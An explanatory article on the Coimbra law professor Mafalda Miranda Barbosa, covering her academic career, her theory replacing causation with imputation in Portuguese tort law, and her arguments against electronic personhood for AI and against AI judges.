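# Mafalda Miranda Barbosa: career, theory of causation and work on AI liability

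## Who is Mafalda Miranda Barbosa, and what has her career at Coimbra been?

Mafalda Miranda Barbosa (Ana Mafalda Castanheira Neves de Miranda Barbosa) is a Portuguese legal scholar and a full professor at the Faculty of Law of the University of Coimbra. Her main field is civil liability, or tort, which is the duty to compensate someone for harm done outside a contract. In her doctoral thesis, *Do nexo de causalidade ao nexo de imputação* (2013), or "From the causal link to the link of imputation", she argued that courts should treat the connection between conduct and harm as a legal judgement about responsibility rather than a physical fact. She has since written on data protection and artificial intelligence. Her book *Inteligência artificial* (2024), now in its second edition, opens with the question whether a machine could be a legal person.

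A person injured by an AI system may have no contract with anyone behind it and must then rely on tort law, which normally requires proof that somebody was at fault and that this fault led to the injury. In *IA, riscos e responsabilidade* (2024), Barbosa explained why both are difficult to prove. AI systems work over networks, so a lost connection or a hacker may have caused a failure. They can change through learning after they are sold and act in ways nobody programmed, so a harmful result does not in itself show that the user was careless. They also depend on data that neither programmer nor user fully controls, and several companies may have contributed to the finished product. In most situations, she wrote, nobody can identify the true cause. Proof is even harder because companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, most people could not read them anyway, and with deep learning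 even the programmers cannot retrace how the software reached a decision.

### From the doctorate to a full professorship

Barbosa was publishing on tort well before she had her doctorate. In 2005 Almedina published her *Liberdade versus Responsabilidade* ("Freedom versus responsibility"), which uses the "cable cases" to examine whether precaution can serve as a ground of liability. In a typical cable case, a building crew cuts a power line and a nearby factory loses a day's production, although none of the factory's property is damaged. Whether the factory can recover its losses is a long-standing question about how far liability should extend.

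António Pinto Monteiro, a Coimbra civil lawyer, supervised Barbosa's 2013 doctoral thesis in civil law, which Princípia published as a book the same year. She then published a book on new perspectives on the causal link in 2014 and a set of lectures on civil liability, *Lições de responsabilidade civil*, in 2017.

Going by the bylines of her articles, Barbosa became an associate professor between 2018 and 2024 and a full professor between 2024 and 2026. She signed *Haftungsbegründende Kausalität e haftungsausfüllende Kausalität* (2017) and *A reforma francesa da responsabilidade civil* (2018), an article on the reform of French tort law, as *professora auxiliar*, or assistant professor. Holders of a doctorate enter the Portuguese professorial career at this rank. By the last issue of 2024 of the *Revista Brasileira de Direito Civil*, a Brazilian civil law journal, she was *professora associada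 com agregação*. An associate professor is one rank higher, and the *agregação* is a separate title that scholars earn in public examinations some years after the doctorate. Candidates for a full professorship must hold it. She signed *O papel do jurista no século XXI* (2026), a paper for the Lisbon Academy of Sciences on the role of the jurist in this century, as *professora catedrática*, or full professor, the highest rank.

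She also belongs to the law faculty's research institute, the Instituto Jurídico (in English, the University of Coimbra Institute for Legal Research). She signed as one of its researchers in 2017 and as a member in 2018, and still listed it as an affiliation in 2026.

The title of Barbosa's Academy paper echoes an essay by the legal philosopher A. Castanheira Neves on the jurist's role "in our times", and she relies on his work on legal method for one of her main distinctions, between explaining or predicting judgments and justifying them. An account of the psychological, political and economic factors behind judges' decisions may help a lawyer predict the next judgment, but it does not give the judge a reason for deciding one way or the other. Barbosa sees law as a matter of justification, so for her a theory that only explains or predicts does not answer the lawyer's question. She takes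 a similar approach in her work on causation.

Her recent books still focus on tort law, even when the subject is new. *Proteção de dados e responsabilidade civil* (2026), on data protection, begins with the right to compensation under Article 82 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and then turns to the Portuguese rules.

### Teaching and supervision

Barbosa's largest textbook, *Lições de teoria geral do direito civil*, is on the general theory of civil law, and its third edition runs to more than a thousand pages. The general theory is the part of private law that students need first. It covers who can hold rights, what a right is, how people bind themselves by agreement and when the agreement fails. Much of the book is about this last topic, with long treatments of mistake, deceit and duress.

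Barbosa covers liability early in the book, on pages 83 to 120, because she counts responsibility among the fundamental principles of civil law, along with autonomy and good faith. Ethical personalism, the view that law has the human person at its centre, comes first among these principles. Some five hundred pages later, after human beings and then companies and associations, a part titled "Other subjects of the legal relation?" discusses animals and then, for about five pages, "electronic persons" and artificial intelligence. The book thus presents the legal status of machines to students as a question about who counts as a person.

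Barbosa has supervised work related to her own research. In October 2017 Francisco Jaime Andrade Neto presented a master's dissertation at Coimbra, written under her guidance. *O problema da configuração do nexo de causalidade* (Neto, 2017) examines doctors' liability, where so many unpredictable factors are at work that a patient often cannot show what the doctor's conduct contributed to the outcome. Neto tested the existing theories of causation on real and hypothetical cases and found them insufficient. He proposed objective imputation, in which the court attributes the harm by legal criteria, as a possible solution. Barbosa's own thesis takes a similar approach.

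She also lectures outside Coimbra. The programme of the *IX Curso de Pós-Graduação em Direito da Responsabilidade Civil* (2026), an online postgraduate course from the University of Lisbon's Centro de Investigação de Direito Privado, lists her for two sessions. The one on 4 November 2026 covers the two kinds of causation that she distinguishes in her own work. Liability-grounding causation links a person's conduct to the violation of a right, such as a bodily injury. Liability-filling causation links that violation to the resulting losses, such as the injured person's lost wages. Her other session is on non-pecuniary damage, meaning harm such as pain or distress that has no market price. The programme assigns the session on artificial intelligence to Henrique Sousa Antunes of the Portuguese Catholic University.

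### Civil liability under Article 483

The basic rule of Portuguese tort law is Article 483 of the Civil Code of 1966. Anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, violates another person's right, or breaks a legal rule meant to protect other people's interests, must compensate the injured person for the resulting damage. Lawyers draw five conditions from this rule, all of which a claim must meet: an act or omission within the defendant's control, wrongfulness, fault, damage, and a causal link.

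The Code separates wrongfulness from fault, though the two look similar. Suppose a pharmacist sells a contaminated medicine that makes a customer ill. The law protects a person's body against injury by anyone, so the customer's illness points to wrongfulness. Fault depends on whether a careful pharmacist would have noticed the contamination. Barbosa traces this two-step test to the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Jhering and contrasts it with French law, which uses a single concept, *faute*, for both steps.

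French law has no list of protected interests, so its courts must limit liability by other means, chiefly the causal link. German and Portuguese law filter claims earlier, at the stage of wrongfulness. The factory's claim in the cable case is therefore notoriously difficult in Germany and Portugal, while a French rapporteur told a congress in Bristol in 1998 that French jurists appeared to have neither the problem nor a name for it.

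Article 483 itself contains two forms of wrongfulness. The first is the violation of a right, by which Barbosa means an absolute right, one that holds against everybody. The standard examples are life, bodily integrity and property. A purely financial loss violates no such right, so the factory in the cable case will usually get nothing under this heading, although Portuguese scholars are not unanimous on the point. The second is the breach of a rule that protects others, such as a safety regulation. A financial loss can count here, provided the rule was meant to prevent it.

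Barbosa adds abuse of right as a third form. A person abuses a right by exercising it against the principles that justify it. The Portuguese version requires neither intent nor immorality, while its narrower German counterpart covers only intentional harm contrary to good morals. Some circumstances, such as self-defence, exclude wrongfulness. Her book *O tríptico da exclusão da ilicitude* (2023) sorts them into grounds of legitimation, justification and non-imputation.

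Fault means intent or negligence, and the injured person normally has to prove it. From Article 491 onwards, however, the Code presumes fault where harm comes from a person whom someone else had a duty to supervise, from a building, from things or animals in someone's charge, or from a dangerous activity. The defendant must then show that there was no fault. Most lawyers read these provisions only as rules about the burden of proof, but Barbosa holds that they presume wrongfulness as well. She argues that these risks exceed what is normal even in a society full of risks, and that whoever faces such a risk must take every measure of care to protect others. On her reading, the presumption rests on this duty, and the harm suggests that somebody has neglected it.

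On the traditional view, the causal link is a single connection between the defendant's wrongful and negligent conduct and the losses for which the claimant wants compensation. Article 563 limits those losses to what the injured person would probably not have suffered without the injury. But Barbosa noted in 2017 that the link also matters at an earlier point. A death may have some connection with a person's behaviour and still be caused by natural forces, in which case nobody has acted wrongfully. A court must therefore decide whose doing the death was before it can decide whether there was a wrong at all.

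Everything so far concerns fault liability. Under strict liability, the defendant pays without having been at fault, usually because he or she controls a risk or profits from it. Portuguese law allows this only in cases that a statute names. The Lisbon course covers the main ones, including the liability of employers for the people working under them, of motor vehicle owners, and of people who use animals for their own purposes. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove that the harm is connected to the risk, which is also difficult.

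Barbosa sees a drawback in strict liability, because the statutes that impose it usually cap compensation and a badly injured person may not recover the whole loss. She also objects to it on principle. She places fault liability on a higher ethical level because holding people liable for their faults treats them as responsible agents. She still accepts that some activities have features that make strict liability the better rule, and in 2024 she wrote that harm caused by AI had seemed to her to be such a case.

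## What did her doctoral thesis argue about causation?

Barbosa's thesis, *Do nexo de causalidade ao nexo de imputação*, argues that judges and scholars treated causation so inconsistently that they often could not reach a just result on a sound legal basis. Countless claims for compensation failed, she wrote, because the claimant could not establish the causal link. She proposed replacing the physical link with imputation, the legal judgement that the defendant must answer for the harm.

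She summarized the theory in an October 2018 talk at the Portuguese Catholic University titled "Civil liability without causation", a phrase she admitted was perhaps a heresy. The talk appeared in Sequeira's collection *Responsabilidade* (2020).

### The tests she rejects

Under the but-for test, which continental lawyers call the *conditio sine qua non*, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Barbosa objects that the test is too broad. In one of her examples, doctors fail to perform a caesarean, and the child suffers injuries that require physiotherapy for life. Ten years later a car kills the child outside the physiotherapist's office. The child would not have been there without the doctors' mistake, so the test counts the mistake as a cause of the death, and nothing in the test itself explains why the doctors should not be liable for it.

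The test also works badly when the harm depends on someone's decision. If an investor loses money after following bad advice, the court has to work out what the investor would have done without it, which treats a free choice as predictable. When there are several possible causes, the test can be too narrow and leave an injured person without compensation.

English-speaking scholars developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test to deal with some of these cases. Under this test, conduct is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm. Suppose two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. Neither fire passes the but-for test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Both pass the NESS test, because each is a necessary part of a set of conditions (the fire, the wind, the dry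 timber) that would have been enough without the other fire. Barbosa still rejects the NESS test along with the but-for test, because both rely on the idea of a necessary condition. The NESS test also doesn't help when only one of two sources caused the harm and nobody knows which.

Portuguese courts generally use adequate causation. The conduct must be a but-for cause of the harm, and conduct of that kind must be apt to produce such harm in the normal course of events. Lawyers usually base this test on the word "probably" in Article 563 of the Civil Code. Barbosa's main objection is that the answer depends on how the court describes the facts. A light blow to the face is unlikely to kill a person, but it may well kill a severe haemophiliac. The court's choice of description therefore determines the result, which is why critics call adequacy a *Leerformel*, or empty formula. The court must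 also decide how probable the harm had to be, and whether to judge this from the position of the defendant, an average person or an ideal observer.

She illustrates the difficulty with a 1987 decision of the German Federal Court of Justice. A doctor had wrongly removed a child's only working kidney, and the mother donated one of her own. The court held the doctor responsible for the mother's loss too, because the danger he had created prompted her donation. Barbosa replies that an error on one patient's body does not, in any natural sense, cause an injury to somebody else's. The court can find an adequate cause here only by assuming that people always respond to such a situation in the same way.

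Some scholars instead ask whether the rule the defendant broke was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Barbosa considers this approach too static, and it requires a rule with an identifiable purpose, but her own model keeps part of the idea.

### From causation to imputation

The thesis traces the history of causation in law from Roman times to the present. Barbosa concluded that the meaning of causation depends partly on the purpose a legal system gives tort law, so she examined that purpose. She gave the central place to corrective justice, the principle that a person who wrongs another must make good the loss. But she thinks tort law is more than a way of restoring a balance between the parties, because it makes sense only between persons who are free and can therefore be responsible for what they do.

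Barbosa argues that physical causation cannot identify the person responsible for a harm. The Italian jurist Giacomo Venezian had wanted to base all liability on it, but Barbosa replies that the victim is also a cause, since there would have been no harm without someone to suffer it. Something other than causation must therefore explain why the loss should move from the victim to someone else.

This is also why she treats liability-grounding causation (from conduct to violation) separately from liability-filling causation (from violation to losses). The thesis concentrates on liability-grounding causation in cases where rights are violated.

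Her model for that stage begins with duties of care. Because people live among others, they must take care not to injure them. Barbosa wrote in *Haftungsbegründende Kausalität e haftungsausfüllende Kausalität* (2017) that someone who breaches such a duty passes from being responsible *for* other people to being answerable *to* them, and acquires a sphere of risk, the range of possible harms for which that person will in principle have to answer. Sometimes a special role fixes the sphere in advance. Otherwise the defendant must have increased the risk, and the breach of a duty of care can show this. The defendant must have been able to foresee the sphere of risk, but need not have been able to foresee each injury within it.

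Imputation is ruled out at the outset if the conduct could not have produced the harm, if the defendant created no risk or reduced an existing one, or if the harm came from an event beyond anyone's control. The court also has to consider whether lawful conduct would have caused the same harm.

The court then compares the defendant's sphere with three others:

- **Ordinary life.** If the defendant merely brought the victim to the place where the harm occurred, and the danger there was one to which everybody is exposed, the general risk of life absorbs the defendant's. The doctors who failed to perform the caesarean would probably escape liability for the road accident on this ground.
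- **The victim.** A defendant who breaches a duty takes the risk of meeting an unusually fragile person. This changes if the weakness is so rare and serious that the victim should have taken special precautions, or if the victim freely chose to face the danger.
- **Third parties.** If the duty was meant to prevent a third person's act, the defendant answers for the result. If it was not, the court weighs how far the defendant had raised the risk and whether the third person acted intentionally. One of them may be liable alone, or both together.

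At the filling stage, Barbosa looks at what the violated right allows its holder to do. Ownership of a taxi includes using it to earn fares, so a driver who wrecks the taxi must also pay for the fares its owner loses during repairs. Critics doubt that the two stages need different tests. The German scholars Zimmermann and Kleinschmidt argued that if someone breaks a fence and lets the neighbour's cows escape, the but-for test governs both the damage to the fence and the loss of the cows. Barbosa replies that such critics misplace the boundary between the stages. If a man breaks his leg in an accident and then his collarbone when the ambulance crashes, the second fracture violates his bodily integrity again and raises a new grounding question, while his lost wages belong to the filling stage.

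Barbosa returned to the division between grounding and filling causation in her 2025 book, *Causalidade fundamentadora e causalidade preenchedora da responsabilidade civil*. More than two-thirds of it deals with grounding causation, including a comparison of Roman, German, French and Austrian answers to uncertain alternative causation. The book also has a chapter on filling causation, with an interpretation of Article 563, and an excursus on contractual liability, which was outside the subject of the thesis.

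### Two hunters and one bullet

Suppose two hunters carelessly fire towards a path at the same moment, with guns of the same calibre. One bullet hits a walker, and nobody can tell whose it was. Lawyers use the term "uncertain alternative causation" for cases like this, in which one of several possible sources caused the harm but nobody can show which.

Under the but-for test, the walker has to prove against each hunter that the injury would not have happened without his shot. She cannot prove this against either, so she gets no compensation, even though one of them certainly shot her. The second hunter's carelessness leaves her worse off and the first hunter better off, because she would have recovered in full if only one hunter had been there.

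On Barbosa's model, the court starts with what each hunter did before the bullet landed. Each fired carelessly and so acquired a sphere of risk that includes gunshot wounds to people on the path. A bullet is not an ordinary danger that all walkers face, and the walker did nothing to bring it on herself. Neither hunter's sphere absorbs the other's, since they behaved equally badly. Both are therefore jointly liable under Article 497 of the Civil Code, which applies when several people are responsible for the same damage. The walker can claim the whole sum from either hunter, and the one who pays can recover a share from the other. The usual reading of Article 497 requires a causal link for each defendant, but Barbosa requires only that more than one person be responsible.

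Proof comes only after this judgement. In the talk in Sequeira's collection, Barbosa held that the victim must prove the injury and that the defendant's conduct was involved in the events that led to it. The rest is a legal evaluation for the judge.

Following António Menezes Cordeiro, she also argues that the traditional view contradicts itself. Its supporters say that a hypothetical cause makes nobody liable and excuses nobody. But either hunter's shot may be the hypothetical cause, and when both hunters go free, each man's shot has in effect excused the other man. This argument is not conclusive, since a traditional lawyer can answer that the hunters go free because the walker failed to prove which shot caused the harm, and that no hypothetical shot excused anyone.

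The dispute is then about who should bear the uncertainty, and Barbosa has a better argument on this point. In her 2014 book, she wrote that those who created the sphere of risk should bear the risk that the cause cannot be proved. Portugal's supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça, quoted the passage in *Processo nº 154/10.8TBCDR.S1* (2015). Those who created the risk are liable only as long as the doubt lasts. The ruling allows each defendant to prove that he did not cause the harm, so a hunter whose gun fired a different kind of bullet would not be liable.

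### Objections to the theory

If neither hunter can clear himself, one of them will share the cost of an injury he did not inflict. Barbosa accepts this and points out that the law already makes people pay for harm they did not cause. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, and the owner of a parked car is liable if it catches fire and explodes. The comparison is limited because those are cases of strict liability, for which Portuguese law requires a statute. Section 830 of the German Civil Code expressly covers uncertain alternative causation, but Portugal has no equivalent, so her solution depends heavily on her reading of Article 497.

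For fault liability, the model requires misconduct before anyone has to pay. Barbosa discussed this requirement in *Causalidade alternativa incerta e responsabilidade ambiental* (2023), about an outbreak of legionnaires' disease near Lisbon in 2014. Health authorities traced the outbreak to a cooling tower at a fertiliser factory, but they also found the bacteria in two other companies' towers, and nobody identified the strain that had infected the claimant. The Lisbon Court of Appeal rejected his claim in 2019. At the time, no legal rule specified how the factory should clean its towers, and the court did not consider running them a dangerous activity. Barbosa replied that a duty of care can exist without a statute, but she accepted that her model applies only once a court has found a breach.

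It is harder to say whether courts can use "sphere of risk" to decide cases or only to label the result. In some situations it gives them more guidance than adequacy does. The haemophiliac's attacker is liable even if he knew nothing of the illness, because he broke a duty and must take his victims as he finds them. The exception is where the victim should have taken special precautions. But how rare a weakness must be, or how far a third party's intentional act outweighs the risk that the defendant created, remains a matter of degree, so two judges could apply the model faithfully and disagree.

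In other cases her theory adds little. In 1968 the German Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a man who had a medical examination after a road accident. Doctors found an unrelated brain disease, and he had to retire early. The court refused to make the driver pay for his lost income, because the rule against injuring people is not meant to protect them from the discovery of an illness, which is a general risk of life. Barbosa reaches the same result for nearly the same reason, by comparing the driver's sphere with that of ordinary life.

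The filling stage leaves even more room for the judge's values. In 1976 the German court awarded a prostitute who could not work for thirty days after an accident only enough to cover basic needs. Five years later, an Austrian court awarded lost earnings in a similar case. Barbosa would refuse the earnings because, in her view, the right to bodily integrity does not include using one's body in this way. Someone with a different view of personal autonomy could apply her test and agree with the Austrian court.

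The Brazilian scholar Eduardo Nunes de Souza objects to the whole approach. In *Nexo causal e culpa na responsabilidade civil* (2018), he argued that judges must respect causation as a legal requirement and must not confuse it with fault or replace it with a "link of imputation". He wrote that doing either has largely served to let judges decide by what they suppose to be fair. Barbosa's work contains an answer to this. She says judges already decide that way when they stretch adequate causation to reach a result they feel is just, and a theory that states the values involved at least makes them easier to dispute.

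She also denies that imputation can be reduced to fault, although a breach of duty is relevant to both. A driver at fault may still not be liable for a particular injury, because it belongs to the victim's sphere or to ordinary life.

### Reception in Portugal

Parts of Barbosa's theory had support before she wrote. Paulo Mota Pinto defended the division between grounding and filling causation in 2008, and she credits his work. She acknowledges that most Portuguese authors hesitate to impose liability in cases of uncertain alternative causation, though Mota Pinto, João Calvão da Silva and Manuel Carneiro da Frada support doing so.

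Two rulings of May 2015 came closer to her position. In one, before the Coimbra Court of Appeal, a landowner had sold his pines up to the boundary of his property. The buyer also cut down some of the neighbour's trees, and nobody could prove which of them had got the boundary wrong, the seller or the buyer. The court held both liable because the damage fell within the "sphere of risk or responsibility" that their sale had created.

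Two weeks later the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça decided the case in which it quoted her book. Eight people had fought with hoes and a sledgehammer on Christmas Eve 2004, and four of them sued the others for their injuries. The trial court dismissed every claim because nobody could show who had struck whom. The supreme court unanimously reversed this and held the participants jointly liable, but each claimant had to bear an eighth of their own loss for having joined in. The court cited Barbosa twice but did not adopt her theory as a whole. The judges kept the but-for test and applied it to the group, reasoning that the injuries would not have happened without the fight. This reasoning fits less well in the case of two hunters who have never met.

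The Supremo Tribunal de Justiça later went further in *Processo nº 6314/16.0T8LSB.L1.S1* (2025), a case about a gas explosion. Three companies supplied gas to flats in the building, and nobody could establish whose gas had leaked. The court still held one of them, Lisboagás, liable for the whole loss under the strict liability rule for gas installations. Lisboagás argued that the judgment was unequal and disproportionate because the other suppliers were not parties to the case. It also blamed workers who had pierced a gas pipe in another flat on the same floor. The court rejected the challenge because the origin of the leak remained unproved, Lisboagás had not shown that the leak originated outside the "sphere of risks" it had created, and the company could still sue the other suppliers for a contribution.

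According to the judgment, the claimant had to prove the harmful event and that the company's source of risk was involved in the events that led to the damage. This is almost the formula Barbosa used in her 2018 talk. But the 2025 decision does not name her, and the judges said they were not giving up the but-for condition.

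## How did she come to write about AI, robots and digital law?

Barbosa was speaking publicly about AI by 16 November 2017, when she gave a talk at a congress on law and robotics in Coimbra. Nine months earlier, on 16 February, the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. In paragraph 59(f) of its resolution, Parliament urged the Commission to create, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. In her talk, Barbosa argued against electronic personality, which would make a machine a legal person able to hold rights and duties. The Centro de Direito do Consumo published the talk in *Direito e Robótica* (2020), a volume of papers from the congress.

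In January 2020 she published an article on robo-advisers, programs that give investors automated advice. The same month Maria Manuel Vasconcelos presented a Coimbra master's dissertation on AI and legal personality, which Barbosa had supervised. Barbosa then published two articles in a Portuguese journal on liability law. In the first, from 2020, she examined where the traditional models of liability have difficulty with AI and what might replace them. The second, a shorter article from 2021, was about causation. Also in 2021, she and three co-editors published *Direito Digital e Inteligência Artificial*, a volume of exchanges between Brazil and Europe, with a chapter by her on harm caused by AI.

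The first edition of her book *Inteligência artificial* also came out that year, with a subtitle placing the subject "between utopia and dystopia". Its opening part begins with the case for electronic personality. She developed her answer in *Direitos da pessoa “digital” ou direitos na época digital?* (Barbosa, 2024), a paper she presented at the Lisbon Academy of Sciences on 18 January 2024. A year later she spoke to the same audience about whether software could replace a judge, and the Academy published that paper in 2026. Her book on data protection and liability also came out in 2026.

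We can only infer why a tort lawyer took up these subjects, but the texts give some good clues. António Pinto Monteiro, who had supervised her thesis, led the research group behind the 2017 congress. Barbosa told the congress that the debate about electronic persons was really about liability, not about giving robots rights. AI also raises a problem she already knew well, uncertain alternative causation. If one company writes a program and another updates it, a court may be unable to tell whose error caused an accident. Her 2024 paper listed data protection first among the safeguards people need against AI, because personal data are the main raw material of machine learning.

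Barbosa's philosophical position also predates her work on AI. In the paper on AI judges, she notes that her discussion of the foundations of law closely follows her 2013 thesis. The passage concerns A. Castanheira Neves's argument that law rests on a community of persons who owe one another respect. In 2017 she had already used his work to separate two questions about robots: what rule would settle a particular dispute (*quid iuris*), and what makes a rule count as law at all (*quid ius*). In her view, the answer to the second question limits the acceptable answers to the first, so a convenient solution is unacceptable if it conflicts with human dignity.

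### The case for electronic personality

In 2017 Barbosa considered who would be liable if a self-driving car injured a pedestrian. The manufacturer could argue that the car had no defect because it was built to learn from its surroundings. The rules on motor vehicles make the person with effective control of the car liable, but it is unclear who that is when the car drives itself. In its resolution, the Parliament made the general point that the more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to treat it as a tool of its maker, owner or user. If the car were an electronic person, the pedestrian would have the same defendant however the people behind the car divided the blame. Electronic personhood could also settle who owns an invention or a text that a machine produces.

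A second argument is based on autonomy. John Sullins argued in 2006 that a robot can be a moral agent if it has significant autonomy and its behaviour is intentional. The usual reply is that a program only does what somebody designed it to do, whereas a human could have acted otherwise. Some neuroscientists doubt that humans are free in this sense. In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement and report when they had decided to make it. He found that brain activity began before the reported decision. If unconscious processes determine what people do, humans and machines are in the same position, and the law must hold both responsible or neither.

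The analogy with companies avoids these questions about minds. A company has no will of its own, yet it can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Nineteenth-century German jurists came to treat legal personality as a technical concept that applied to anything the law defined as a person. On this view, an algorithm could in principle be a legal person.

Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, gave the idea a more precise form in 2018. He distinguished the risks that software acts independently, that its actions become inseparable from its users' actions, and that many systems interact. For independent software he proposed a limited legal personality, which would let it make contracts on someone else's behalf. For the other risks he proposed treating human and machine as an association, or creating a common pool to cover losses. Critics say that electronic personality would shield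 the people behind the machine from liability, and Teubner answers that limited companies already do this.

### Persons and companies

In a 2024 paper, Barbosa rejects electronic personality as legally unnecessary and ethically degrading. She first objects to the idea of personhood it rests on. If intelligence made someone a person, and intelligence meant processing information, a computer might rank above a baby or a patient in a coma. She blames this idea on a tradition, from Descartes through the Enlightenment, that reduces the human being to a reasoning mind.

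Her alternative comes from Christian theology. According to the doctrine of the Trinity, God is one being in three persons, who are distinguished by their relations to one another. For example, the Father is Father only in relation to the Son. Human beings are made in God's image, so they too are persons in relation to others. Barbosa takes much of this from Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI. She adds that a person is more than a set of relations, because each human being is also a unity of body, mind, spirit and soul.

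She uses Castanheira Neves to explain why this relation creates duties. People need others to learn a language, get help and inherit a culture, but they can still treat those others with indifference. Respect begins only when one person recognizes another as an end and as an equal. Dignity therefore does not depend on any measurable ability, so a patient in a coma keeps it and a machine cannot acquire it by performing better.

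Barbosa treats autonomy in the same way. She holds that freedom means deciding with regard for other people, which is more than picking one of several options. A program may choose a route without help, but it follows rules somebody else gave it and does not care about the people its choice affects. She relies on the philosopher Joaquim Braga to argue against Libet. Braga pointed out that the participants in Libet's experiment did not have to choose between different actions and could have moved at another moment. An experiment on such a small decision shows little about how a person weighs a promise against someone else's need.

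Barbosa's argument draws on her faith, but she holds that it also has force for those who leave the theology out. Western law, she writes, inherited its idea of dignity from the Judaeo-Christian tradition, and even without the theology that idea still points to relations between people. She also cites the Italian legal philosopher Francesco D'Agostino, who argued that dialogue presupposes that each speaker recognizes the other as having equal worth. This reasoning supports the view that all human beings are persons. To exclude machines, she also has to show that no machine could ever take part in such a relation, but she mostly asserts that computers cannot act ethically, however sophisticated they become.

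In 2017 she said that it might begin to make sense to discuss legal personality for robots if they could think and feel and had something like a human brain. But she argued that a law made to keep order between humans and non-humans would have lost its ethical basis. This does not settle what anyone would owe to a machine that could feel. She concluded that the law should forbid the transfer of a human brain to a computer, while leaving room for research on AI within ethical limits.

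Her argument against a purely functional personality does not depend on theology. The law *recognizes* human beings as persons because their dignity requires it, but it *grants* personality to companies because this helps people pursue shared purposes. The only human purpose Barbosa can find for an electronic person is to free the operator from liability, which would contradict a legal order that treats people as responsible for what they do.

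She does not think Teubner's comparison with limited companies justifies the proposal. Limited liability protects the members of a company from its debts. If someone acting for the company wrongfully injures a passer-by, that individual remains liable, and the company's liability is an additional guarantee. A company can also pay from its own assets, while an algorithm has none. As Barbosa reads him, Teubner himself accepts that personality for algorithms would make sense only if they had economic resources and could pursue profits of their own.

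A legislature could make up for robots' lack of assets by requiring a fund for each one. At the 2017 congress Pinto Monteiro asked who would have to pay into it: the owners, the manufacturers or even the robots. If the owners or manufacturers pay, compulsory insurance would achieve much the same thing without creating a new kind of person. Nathalie Nevejans had recommended insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, in a 2016 study for the Parliament that Barbosa cites. Barbosa therefore has the stronger argument on compensation. It would be weaker if software came to earn and hold its own money, although her ethical objection would remain.

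At the end of the 2024 paper, Barbosa supports four "neuro-rights" to protect people from technology that can read or influence the brain: freedom to decide whether to use it, privacy of brain data, protection from mental manipulation, and continuity of personal identity. She regards them as part of the general right of personality that civil law already protects, and wants lawyers to work out what they cover when applied to the new technology.

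### Could software replace a judge?

Barbosa's paper on AI judges begins with two recent Portuguese controversies. Defence lawyers suspected that the Lisbon Court of Appeal had used AI to draft a ruling, because the ruling cited laws and cases that did not exist. A decision of the country's sports arbitration tribunal, dated 31 December 2024, raised similar doubts because it cited non-existent works and contained Brazilian turns of phrase.

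She accepts the use of AI in legal work. Software can search large collections of rulings, find cases similar to the one at hand and point out the differences. But she thinks it must not become the lawyer's only source, or the same solutions will keep coming back without anybody questioning them. The results may also be imprecise, because legal language changes with the period and the author.

She also accepts the use of AI to predict risk. It can help a company check another business for hidden problems before buying it, or help a lawyer estimate whether a claim will succeed. Investors who fund other people's lawsuits for a share of the winnings may find it especially useful because they have to assess many cases quickly. But she separates predicting a judgment from justifying it, so she does not think a forecast can guide the judge.

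The forecasts she cites were not very reliable. Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported in 2016 that their model correctly predicted about 79 per cent of decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. In 2019 Conor O'Sullivan and Joeran Beel found that more than 30 per cent of their model's answers would be wrong, and concluded that it was probably unsuitable for deciding cases. Their model worked from the final documents of cases the Court had already decided, which is easier than forecasting a pending case. Both studies predate today's language models, so they provide little evidence of what AI can do now.

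### Impartiality and reasons

Barbosa argues that software used to judge cases can carry the biases of the people who program it, so the problem of impartiality moves from the judge to the programmer. She is answering supporters of automated judging, who say that software has no emotions and no stake in the result. Portuguese law has detailed impartiality rules for judges but no such rules for programmers. Judges may not hear a case in which they or their spouse is a party, and the parties can challenge a judge who has accepted gifts from one of them or is a close friend or serious enemy of either.

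Judges must also give reasons for their decisions, so that the parties and higher courts can check them. Barbosa argues that a program does not reach its decision through arguments, and that it may be impossible to retrace how it got there. A human judge who had to approve the program's decision would face the same difficulty. She sees a similar concern behind Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people.

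A legislature could meet part of this objection by extending the rules on conflicts of interest to developers, although it would be hard to apply them to everyone who worked on a large system. Barbosa's point about reasons is weaker, because by her own distinction reasons have to justify the decision, not explain how the judge reached it. A higher court reviews the written argument without reconstructing the judge's thoughts, and it could review an argument written by a program in the same way. Barbosa would then have to show that the program's argument was bad, or that only a person may give it.

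Some lawyers propose a more modest role for AI, as an assistant to the judge. Barbosa discusses a list of possible tasks that Marco Carvalho Gonçalves presented at a Lisbon colloquium in June 2024. She rejects the use of blood pressure and other biometric data to detect false testimony, because it would endanger fundamental rights and the judge's freedom to weigh the evidence. Other tasks look mechanical but are not. For example, a program might check whether a claim is before the right court. But if a worker sues for unpaid fees, the answer may depend on whether the contract was for employment or services, and deciding that requires interpreting the law and the facts.

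### Judgement and calculation

Castanheira Neves divides a court's ruling into a decision and a judgement. The decision is an act of will, since somebody must finally settle the dispute. In the judgement, the court weighs the arguments on both sides and grounds the decision in reasons, which keeps it from being arbitrary.

Barbosa contrasts this with the method of the nineteenth-century positivists, who reduced law to the legislature's rules. On their account, the judge interprets the rule, draws concepts from it and applies it to the facts as in a syllogism. She accepts that software might work in this way. But a rule is general and a case is particular, so the judge must first ask whether the solution the legislature had in mind suits the case. No two cases are identical, and to decide whether the similarities outweigh the differences, the judge must look to the purpose of the rule and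 the principles behind it. Barbosa concludes that judging depends on values and cannot be a calculation.

This conclusion combines a claim about machines with a claim about law. Barbosa says that software works with statistical patterns, has no access to meaning, and cannot now or in the future perform a task that requires intuition, emotion or ethical evaluation. Her sources for this are old for the field. She quotes Cass Sunstein's 2001 statement that computers cannot reason by analogy, and she concludes from a 2023 article by Luciano Floridi on ChatGPT that such systems cannot carry out complex reasoning. The leading models of 2026 can, so this part of her case is out of date. Lawyers can test how well these models handle legal analogies by comparing the models' answers with those of good judges.

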